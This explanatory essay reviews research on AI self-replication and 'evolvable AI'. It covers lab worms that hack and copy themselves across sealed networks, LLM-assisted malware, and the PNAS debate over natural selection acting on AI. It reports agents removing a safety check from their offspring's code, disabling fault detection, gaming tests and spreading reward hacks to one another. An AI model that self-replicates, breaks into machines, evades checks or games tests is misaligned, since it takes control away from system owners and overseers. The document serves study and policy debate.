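OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their models on separate steps of self-replication and found that the models completed few of the important ones. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole task. They tested 32 AI systems, each built on a different model, and gave every system ten attempts to create a running copy of itself on a device it could already access. They told the systems to replicate but not how. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two models.

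Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, or weights, and could run on a personal computer. Success rates rose from one in ten attempts for a model of that size to seven in ten for one with 123 billion parameters. The researchers mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that relies on a company's servers cannot make an independent copy, because the company can shut down both the original and the copy.

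The paper defines a successful copy as one with the same functions as the original. In practice, an attempt succeeded if the copy was running and responded to requests, so a copy with a useful new function would have scored no better than an exact one. Some agents replicated onto devices with missing software, restricted network access or too little storage. The success criterion did not cover whether copies kept the agents' solutions to these problems, so the agents may only have adapted on the spot.

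### Breaking into the next machine

A worm does not start with access to its next host. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, therefore made the agent break into a deliberately vulnerable server before it could set up a copy there. Their organisation, Palisade Research, studies the dangerous capabilities of AI. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

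| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
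| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Leaving out refusals raises some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs.

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing Qwen, a different model, rather than at copying itself. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. The offspring differed from the parent but did not inherit what made it successful. If a Claude agent founded a line this way, every later generation would run on Qwen and would presumably reproduce at Qwen's much lower rate. Anthropic's developers also produced the rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, and no agent inherited that improvement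 from another.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B, used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target, and repeated the process once. The success rate was 19% in the first step, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each step had different targets with different weaknesses, so the figures don't show whether the copies became weaker attackers or the targets became harder. The researchers concluded that copies mostly kept their parents' abilities.

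In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to a machine in the US, and its successors continued to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and they stopped it after the third copy.

At a success rate of 19%, a copy needs about five attempts on average to replace itself, and at 6% it needs about 16. If refusals count as failures, the third step succeeded in 6 of 421 runs, so a copy would need about 70 attempts. Software can retry many times, but each attempt needs a vulnerable machine with hardware powerful enough to run the model.

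Agents gave the copies different startup files and settings, and these differences carried over to the next step because the researchers saved each machine as the agent had left it. Air and colleagues do not report whether any version spread better than another. The weights were meant to stay the same. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website instead of copying its own, so the offspring would not have inherited any improvement in its parent's weights.

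The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The smaller Qwen models reduce that problem but do not remove it.

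### A worm on a sealed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to enter each machine it finds. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. The worm used an unmodified model from 2025 that anyone can download, and the researchers withheld its name and many other details to prevent misuse. According to their project summary, the worm has never run outside the isolated network.

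The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines (61.8%). It took about five days to reach half the network. This is slow for a worm, because the model had to reason at length about every target. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh generation.

The paper also states that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but by its own counts the figure is 70%. The worm gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines on average. The 73.8% figure comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had correctly identified.

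All these figures come from a network that favoured the worm. Every machine was meant to have at least one known weakness and could reach every other machine. There was no antivirus software, active firewall or defender. The researchers also supplied the computing power for the model from a shared pool, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have on captured machines alone. However, a set-up error worked against the worm by making one machine impossible to take over in ten of the 15 runs.

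Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that the researchers made available while it ran, so its abilities were not limited to what the model had learned in training. But people had discovered these flaws and written the instructions for exploiting them. The worm looked up this knowledge and did not have to inherit anything to use it.

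### What the worm's copies passed on

Guan and colleagues did not tell the worm to improve itself. Most of its adjustments were on-the-spot adaptation, such as a script written for one machine. Some changes did reach other copies, however, and an appendix on unexpected behaviour describes several more that might have:

| What changed | Did other copies get it? | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which targets remained | Yes, new copies received it | Not measured separately |
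| Passwords found on captured machines | Yes, copies shared them | Opened further machines |
| A safety check that stopped some copies from starting | The next copy did, but later copies are not reported | Let that copy start |
| A list of machines the worm was not allowed to attack | Not reported | Outside controls blocked any escape |
| Captured machines set to restart the worm | Not reported | Unknown, as researchers removed the change |

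The change to the safety check comes closest to an inherited mutation. The check was supposed to confirm that the worm was inside the test environment, but it failed on certain operating systems and shut down new copies. Several times, a parent read the error message, removed the faulty part from its offspring's code and started the offspring successfully. The offspring's code then differed from its parent's, and the offspring could not have run without that change.

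If that offspring later copied its own code to another machine, the new copy would probably have included the change. The paper does not report whether this happened, or whether lineages with the change reached more machines. Any advantage would have been limited to those operating systems, because the check caused trouble only there. As with the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its markers, the change disabled something instead of adding a function.

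One run gives better evidence that something a copy learns can help others spread. Guan and colleagues accidentally included a file with administrator passwords for the whole test network. The worm found the passwords, shared them between copies, and began to spread much faster. The researchers tried to stop it after 80 hours but missed one copy, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They left this run out of their main results.

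Here the copies clearly acquired something useful and passed it on, and no other run had those passwords. But a password is information that an existing function can use, not a new function, and this information came from the researchers' mistake. Selection between variants also played little part, because the copies shared passwords and the whole population benefited at once. The researchers had also designed the copies to avoid attacking the same machine, which removed much of the competition that could have favoured one variant over another.

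### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

Outside the laboratory, the closest documented case is PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google's security researchers identified in June 2025. It tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, and it contacts Google's language model Gemini to change its own code. The opening summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) discusses it alongside malware used in active operations, but the detailed section describes it as still in development or testing and unable to compromise a victim's device or network.

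Google's analysts examined the malware's code, including the requests it was written to make. In one version, the function that would have replaced the program with Gemini's new code was disabled. Another version asked Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. The analysts inferred that the malware's author wanted "a metamorphic script that can evolve over time". That inference is reasonable, but Google did not report rewritten descendants of the program spreading from machine to machine.

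PROMPTFLUX was designed to change only how its code looked, so even if it had worked, any new function would have been a mistake. Its prompt asked Gemini to disguise the code while keeping the original payload and the instructions for the next rewrite. Each version could then inherit the previous one's disguise and add to it. Gemini could also have changed something else by mistake, and later versions could have inherited that change if the code could still copy itself. Google's account does not describe any such change.

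PROMPTFLUX also depended on Gemini. It requested the latest version of one Gemini model, so it could have gained abilities from Google's upgrades without evolving. This dependence also made it easy to disrupt, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

Google reports that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, in real attacks against Ukraine. While running, the program queried a language model for commands to collect documents and system information. Google called this the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations. Google classes PROMPTSTEAL as a data-stealing program and does not describe it as able to copy itself. Newer samples were better disguised, which Google attributed to continued development.

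Later reports from AI companies also concern people using AI as a tool. The main finding for late 2025 in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is that AI made attackers more productive at research, deception and writing malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people's attempts to misuse its model Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

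### Anthropic's report on AI worms

Anthropic's best-known report on AI worms, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), combines laboratory tests with a forecast and does not describe an actual outbreak. Zhou and Freeman asked whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, which would leave no central system to shut down.

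In the researchers' tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole process, though only in simplified tests. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) adds that the researchers split a program between 15 Android TV boxes.

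Extrapolating from these results, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small replicators possible soon afterwards. They think such a worm might take days to double in number. These predictions concern replication rather than the evolution of new capabilities. A worm that can "figure out unfamiliar devices on its own", as they put it, would have a powerful way to adapt on the spot, but its offspring might have to solve the same problems again.

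Press coverage can blur this difference. Mousicos describes AI worms as learning about new threats as they develop, which readers could easily take to mean that a worm's lineage improves over time. Mousicos also credits Anthropic's report with first identifying the threat, although Guan and colleagues had published their working prototype four months earlier.

In another Anthropic experiment, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers gave three copies of Claude conflicting goals for the same piece of software, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The first replicator in a line would therefore not need a human author, although it had one in Tierra, Avida and nearly all known malware.

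### Behaviour that spreads by example

Agents can also influence each other without copying any code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass, which the instructions prohibited.

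In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them read a record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed. In the first round, 33% cheated. The record was still empty, so imitation could not explain the increase. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

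Later experiments isolated the effect of seeing another agent cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Showing them that the cheat had been rejected did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

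Vaid's result matters because inheritance is usually the hardest condition for running agents to meet. If one agent can pick up another's behaviour by reading its work, a useful trick can spread through a population without anyone copying a program. Unlike a mutation in a parent's code, the trick can also reach agents that are already running. But some agents cheated without an example, so cheating was already within the models' abilities, and seeing examples made it more common. Cheating also didn't lead to more copies of an agent, so the experiments tested how a behaviour spreads, not whether it helps an agent reproduce.

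In another case, an agent seems to have discovered the trick itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a way to redefine the symbols in a statement so that it became trivially true, and saved the method in its memory. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before this, then used the trick to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

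About a quarter of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no power to stop the false proofs. Nobody had written the trick for the agents or wanted it, and other agents picked it up, so it is closer to an undesigned capability than the cheating in Vaid's study. However, it succeeded because it satisfied a checker that people had built. On an open network, a trick would spread like this only if agents had somewhere to share it and a reason to adopt it.

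There is some evidence of the same process in less controlled conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used a message board to exchange ways to cheat. Unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between them, but the foundation says it is unclear how strong this effect was. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been unusually willing to copy what they found.

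### From replication to cumulative evolution

It is now well established that AI agents can replicate in the laboratory, including over several generations. None of these studies demonstrates cumulative evolution, in which inherited improvements build on one another. Guan and colleagues come closest, reporting copies that changed their offspring's code and shared useful information. But they describe separate changes, with no line of descent in which one led to the next.

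Researchers could test for such improvement with a fairly simple comparison, like the ones Ray made in Tierra. They could release an original agent and one of its late descendants into identical sealed networks, without any passwords or notes collected along the way, and compare how they spread. If the descendant did better, they could then find the inherited change responsible and reverse it, as Lenski and colleagues did with the mutation behind EQU. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Air and colleagues report a test like this.

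The experiments were also short. Guan's worm produced about five generations a week. At that pace, the 16,000 generations of the Avida experiment would take about 60 years. Far fewer generations might be enough if a language model made the changes. AlphaEvolve's 48-step method for multiplying matrices took 15 changes, and the worm could produce 15 generations in about three weeks. But AlphaEvolve could return to an earlier program if a change did not help. A worm would have to test its changes by trying to spread, and a copy with a bad change might leave no offspring.

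## The warning that AI could evolve in the wild, and its critics

No experiment has yet shown AI agents building up inherited improvements as they spread. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that governments should act before any experiment shows this. In July they replied in the same journal to a critical letter from Boudry.

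Müller and colleagues use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems are becoming able to copy themselves.
2. Copies can inherit differences, including things an earlier copy learned or deliberately redesigned.
3. In an open setting, variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common, without anyone choosing them.
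4. Any control over copying that is less than perfect favours the variants that escape it.
5. A replicator can harm or manipulate people without being more intelligent than they are.

If all five hold, AI could evolve dangerous traits well before it matches human intelligence.

HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates the last premise with the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. The announcement also quotes Szathmáry's warning of a new "major transition" in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years. The premises don't establish that AI would cause such a transition, because a worm that evolved one new way into other machines would satisfy all of them.

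### An earlier and stronger claim

A bolder version came from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development even if people do the copying. Companies customise earlier systems, reuse their training data and imitate their rivals, so each generation resembles the last. Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes and requires only that successive versions be similar:

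Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and the second measures how the trait changes between parent and copy.

Suppose half of all AI agents hide their mistakes. Each agent that hides mistakes leaves three exact copies, and each of the others leaves one. The covariance between hiding mistakes and the number of copies is 0.5, and the average number of copies is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.25, so the share of agents that hide mistakes rises from 50% to 75%. The share rises by the same amount whether customers bought the extra copies or the agents made them.

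Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company might tell its agent to avoid getting caught breaking the law, while a rival tells its agent never to break it. The first agent has more options, so it may do better and win more customers.

This could be a serious danger, but it differs from self-replicating code gaining functions on its own. One of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Features such as tabbed browsing helped browsers win users, and rivals imitated the most successful browsers, but programmers wrote the features.

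### Breeding, and degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine*, Friederich and Boudry accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Friederich and Boudry call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, but they warn that this does not make it safe. Breeding has also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI in the same way.

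They rely on a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree along several dimensions. In the clearest cases:

- copying is accurate but imperfect, so there is plenty of variation;
- small changes usually have small effects on fitness;
- success depends on an individual's own traits more than on luck.

Friederich and Boudry add that traits should pass mainly from parents to offspring instead of spreading sideways between lineages, and that neither variation nor selection should have much foresight behind it. Judged by the evidence in earlier sections, three familiar systems compare roughly as follows:

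| | Clearest Darwinian case | Tierra | Malware | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Random bit flips | Programmers' edits and rare accidents | A language model's edits |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Usually from one parent | Often from several sources | From one parent |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Competition for memory and processor time | Programmers' choices and defenders' pressure | Mostly scores on tests people chose |

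*The Selfish Machine* lists most computer viruses as a marginal case, because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutations. Even if programs were miscopied as often as DNA, short ones would rarely change. The paper cites an error rate in complex cells of at most one per 10 billion letters copied. At that rate, a genome of three billion letters would pick up about 0.3 changes per copy, while a worm of 100,000 instructions, counting each instruction as a letter, would change in only one copy in 100,000.

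Friederich and Boudry argue that natural selection has less effect when lineages freely share improvements, but they also note that bacteria often exchange genes. Since bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics, sideways inheritance is a weaker reason to doubt that something can evolve.

Foresight matters most to their argument, and they consider it more important in selecting variants than in producing them. By that standard, a language model could write every change to a worm and the worm would still not be domesticated, as long as nobody controlled which versions spread.

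But the scale measures how blind evolution is, not whether people direct it. Friederich and Boudry suggest that intelligent AI systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, which they would not call blind selection. Those systems could still gain functions that no person wrote or selected for.

### The dispute in 2026

Müller and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replied that it remains a breeder, because people set its coding tests. Boudry is right about this, since outside software also decides which agents reproduce. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that breeding can go wrong too, rather than defending the example.

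Breeders of complex AI, they wrote, will have to judge it by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. For instance, if a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the risk but points out that all plant and animal breeders worked this way until recently. Both points can be true, because a programme can still count as breeding even if it produces a disaster.

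*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep whichever comes closest to an evaluator's target. If the target is wrong, generating and testing more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

The two sides also disagree about whether breeding AI for intelligence weakens control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers selected for traits such as milk and fur, which don't affect their control over an animal, whereas intelligence could help an AI system escape. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

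Chess programs are a poor guide to agents that can run commands on other computers. In tests by Air and colleagues, the newest Claude model was far better than older ones at breaking into a machine and installing a working model there. Developers had improved the models' skills needed to spread, whether or not they meant to. But the researchers had told the agents to do this, so the tests show a growing ability to spread, not a growing tendency to escape.

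Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI leverage over people and help it gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because deceiving someone does not give a deployed model more descendants. In some AI systems, however, deceptive behaviour can lead to more descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, and one of its agents got a perfect score by disabling the code that detected its faults. This could have affected which agents had offspring, even without any intention to deceive.

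Boudry is reassured that defenders have kept up with malware for decades without a true catastrophe, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But Boudry also wrote in a paper with Friederich that most computer viruses don't mutate, so we can learn little from their record about how defenders would cope with code that evolves. The record does show that defenders can usually contain malware that skilled programmers keep improving, and those programmers have been a far better source of new functions than copying errors. No one knows whether defenders could also keep up with a language model rewriting thousands of copies at once.

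The two sides also argued over Müller and colleagues' question of whether a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions" was getting closer. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people already knew the possible routes to a pandemic and could have restricted them. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes, and thought regulation could at most have made a pandemic less likely.

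Boudry's original objection is weaker for software than for viruses, because programmers can write a first replicator that already spreads well. In Tierra, parasites soon evolved from a handwritten ancestor with no evolutionary history, although Tierra's programming language was designed to help programs survive mutation.

### Testing the premises

Replication has the best support. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite the tests by Pan and by Air as examples of AI replicating "without explicit prompting" and copying itself without authorisation. This overstates the agents' independence, because Pan's team told its agents to replicate and Air's team told its agents which machine to attack. Still, some agents in both studies produced working copies of themselves.

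There is less evidence for inherited variation in spreading agents. In Guan's experiment, parent agents removed a faulty safety check from their offspring's code, but the paper does not report whether later generations inherited the change. Outside networks, the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that agents can pass on useful changes for many generations when other software manages the population.

Lo and Zhao's model suggests how much faster evolution could be if agents passed on what they learned. In the model, one of two actions used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members choose that action, because a lineage that always makes the same choice will eventually die out. At first, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage with the best mixture. The model gives these average times for the population to eliminate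 99% of the growth it loses by behaving in the old way:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Selection plus inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus one new variant tried per generation | 6.2 |

Learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, so after 22 generations the gap is 0.9²², or about a tenth, of its original size. The lost growth shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so it falls to about 1% of its original level.

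However, learning and search in the model always move behaviour towards the evaluator's target, and the lineage only adjusts how often it uses two actions it already has. The result is good evidence that inherited learning could speed up retuning, but it does not show how a worm would find a new function.

The premise about selection is well established in closed simulations. In Tierra, hyper-parasites spread because they took over other programs' processors, without anyone selecting them. On real networks, the corrupted CIH virus seems to have benefited from an accidental change that most scanners missed. No study has yet shown that an inherited difference helped some AI agents spread more than others.

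Selection without a breeder may also favour helpful behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose copies sometimes all fail at once, for example because they share infrastructure. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, helpful lineages are more likely to be restored, so helpful behaviour can spread even though it slows a lineage's growth. This works only if people can tell which systems were helpful and the systems need people to restore them. A worm that can restart itself does not face this pressure, and most of its victims would not want to restore it.

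The premise about imperfect control depends on the premise about variation, because if every copy were identical, a scanner would only shrink the population. Suppose instead that one copy in 10,000 has an inherited difference that helps it evade the scanner. In each round, the scanner deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of evasive ones, and all survivors multiply equally fast. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies then grows 50-fold per round, so after three rounds evasive copies outnumber ordinary ones by about 12 to 1.

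Ofria's experiments in Avida support this premise, because programs evolved to replicate more slowly only while the system was testing them. Boudry also accepts the premise, and notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But code can escape control without evolving a new capability, since changing only its appearance can be enough to evade a scanner.

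Stricter control can also backfire. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, weak penalties fail to discourage unwanted behaviour, while very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying. Only penalties between these extremes favour real compliance. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than the premise, since even imperfect control can sometimes favour the behaviour people want.

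The claim that harm does not require intelligence is the least controversial. Mirai had no intelligence and still disrupted major websites, although people wrote its attack code. Müller and colleagues go further and suggest that the critical milestone may be the level of complexity at which AI can keep evolving greater complexity. Nobody knows where that level is, and most artificial systems that researchers have tested levelled off.

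### Facts and precaution

Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution of AI dangerous and distinguish it from breeding. Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will at some point escape human control and reproduce, through an accident or a malicious release, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues, unlike Hendrycks, don't claim that AI is already evolving by natural selection.

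The factual disagreements are about how soon AI could start evolving in the wild, whether defenders could contain it and how much harm it would do. Experiments could narrow the first two disagreements, for example by testing whether later generations of an AI worm spread better than the original.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what to do in the meantime. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. They argue for acting on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology. One of Boudry's examples is the suspension of the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine over rare blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. Boudry is more sympathetic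 to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion in lost benefits and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. On expected costs alone, the rule is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above one in 10,000. Two people who put the chance at one in 100 and one in a million would therefore disagree about the rule, and better evidence could settle their disagreement. But someone who always acts on the worst credible outcome would adopt the rule at either probability, so evidence about the probability might not change their decision.

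Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the choice of principle matters less there. It matters more for the wider demand, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, for "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. Such control would be hard to reconcile with models that anyone can download, copy and modify, so it would probably cost much more than a ban. The Rio Declaration passage that Müller and colleagues quote refers to "cost-effective measures", so cost still has to be considered.

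### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" covering five properties of a whole system, including the tools and memory around its model. The last column applies these to the worm that Guan and colleagues released on a sealed network:

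| Property | What assessors would look for | Guan's worm |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Making new copies without help | Yes, in chains averaging about five generations |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code that persist | Partly: copies received information, and some received changed code |
| Variation | Rewriting, further training or merging | Yes, parents sometimes rewrote code |
| Selection | Rewards, market success, survival or evasion | Weak, because copies shared discoveries and avoided competing |
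| Access | Browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside systems | Only inside the sealed network |

A checklist is useful for judging cases like the worm, which had every property to some degree but was still far from demonstrated evolution because its selection was too weak and its inheritance too short-lived.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and models. Their release rules would bar agents from obtaining cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would also have to be able to revoke each variant and show in advance that it shuts down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions.

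Rana and Singh call these rules thresholds, but they set no numerical limits and don't say how much inheritance or variation would be too much. Assessors could measure how many working copies each copy makes on average, because a line that stays below one will die out. They would also need to test whether inherited changes raise that number, since a system can replicate quickly without evolving.

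Lineage records would help malware analysts show that a new function arose without a programmer, a problem they have faced for decades. An investigator could compare parent and offspring directly and see what made each change. But the records would cover only developers who follow the rules, and people who release malware are unlikely to keep any records.
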